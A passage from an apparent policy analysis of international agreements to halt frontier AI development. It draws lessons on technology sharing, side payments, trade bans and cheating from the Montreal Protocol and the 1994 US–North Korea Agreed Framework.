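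Technology is an attractive benefit to offer because the owner can share it and still keep it, but it may also help the recipient break the hold. Dennis and colleagues note that sharing can narrow the gap between the leader and the follower and tempt the follower into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

In Gan's simple catch-up formula, a follower that needs 12 months to reach a halted leader needs only about eight if the leader first gives it enough technology to close half the gap. Quadrupling the follower's research computing power has the same effect. If the leader closed more than about 62 percent of the gap, the follower would catch up in less than Gan's critical window of 6.89 months, and the hold couldn't be sustained even at the start.

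Giving a recipient access to a held model through the owner's servers is safer than giving it a copy, because the owner can monitor its use and cut off access. The recipient could still train its own models on the model's answers. Sharing a narrow system, such as one that only designs medicines, or finished products, such as the medicines themselves, would give the recipient less to copy.

### The Montreal Protocol

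The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that payments can work when the richer parties gain far more from an agreement than it costs them. The protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, because they destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light.

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett cites a US government estimate that the treaty would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Acting alone would have yielded about $1.4 trillion. The United States therefore had good reason to cut CFCs whatever others did, and even more reason to pay others to join. Its position was like that of the leader with C = 3.6 and T = 3.2.

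China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. They were poorer and expected to need many more refrigerators. In 1990 the parties created a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Both joined within two years. Developing countries also got an extra ten years to meet the main deadlines. The fund paid for specific projects, such as converting a factory, so a government couldn't take the money and carry on as before.

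The treaty also banned trade with non-members in CFCs and some products containing them. Barrett considers the threat of this ban essential. Members had their own reason to enforce it, because it kept production from moving to non-members. The threat grew stronger as more countries joined, and eventually every country did.

A certification scheme for AI could use trade in the same way, especially if members controlled the supply of chips. The main difference is the prize for cheating. A country that secretly made CFCs could earn some money but couldn't use them to dominate anyone. Emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, and scientists didn't trace much of the increase to eastern China until 2019. Emissions then fell again, and the ozone layer kept recovering. With AI, a five-year delay in detecting a breakout could end the hold.

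### The 1994 Agreed Framework

In October 1994, the United States tried paying a hostile state to stop a weapons program. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program, including a small reactor at Yongbyon and two larger ones under construction. In return, an international consortium would build two modern reactors, less suitable for making weapons, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year. The two governments would also move toward normal relations.

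The deal was meant to solve the commitment problem by staging the exchange, so that each side held something back in case the other cheated. North Korea would have to satisfy inspectors about its past nuclear work before it received the key parts of the new reactors, and it would finish dismantling the old ones only when the second new reactor was complete. Until then, it kept about 8,000 used fuel rods, from which it could extract plutonium if the deal failed.

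The freeze lasted eight years, and international inspectors monitored it. The larger reactors, which might have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, never operated. But the promised benefits fell behind schedule. Republicans who opposed the deal won control of Congress weeks after it was signed, oil shipments were often late, and workers didn't pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002. Washington also eased sanctions much more slowly than North Korea had expected.

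Meanwhile, North Korea had been seeking another route to a bomb by enriching uranium. American officials confronted it in October 2002 and said it had admitted having such a program, which it later denied. The consortium stopped the oil shipments the next month. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and extracted plutonium from the stored rods. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

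Historians still disagree about whether North Korea never meant to give up nuclear weapons or was hedging against American delays. Either explanation is a problem for a capability hold that relies on payments. A government that wants the capability badly enough can take the money and develop it in secret, and one that would have complied may cheat because it doubts that the rest of the money will come.

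Stopping the oil punished the government for its secret uranium program, but it also ended the plutonium freeze, which inspectors could see was working. A government that was paying a rival not to train large models would face the same choice if it discovered that the rival had a small secret lab. It could keep paying a rival it knew was cheating, or it could stop paying and release the rival's largest data centers from the hold.
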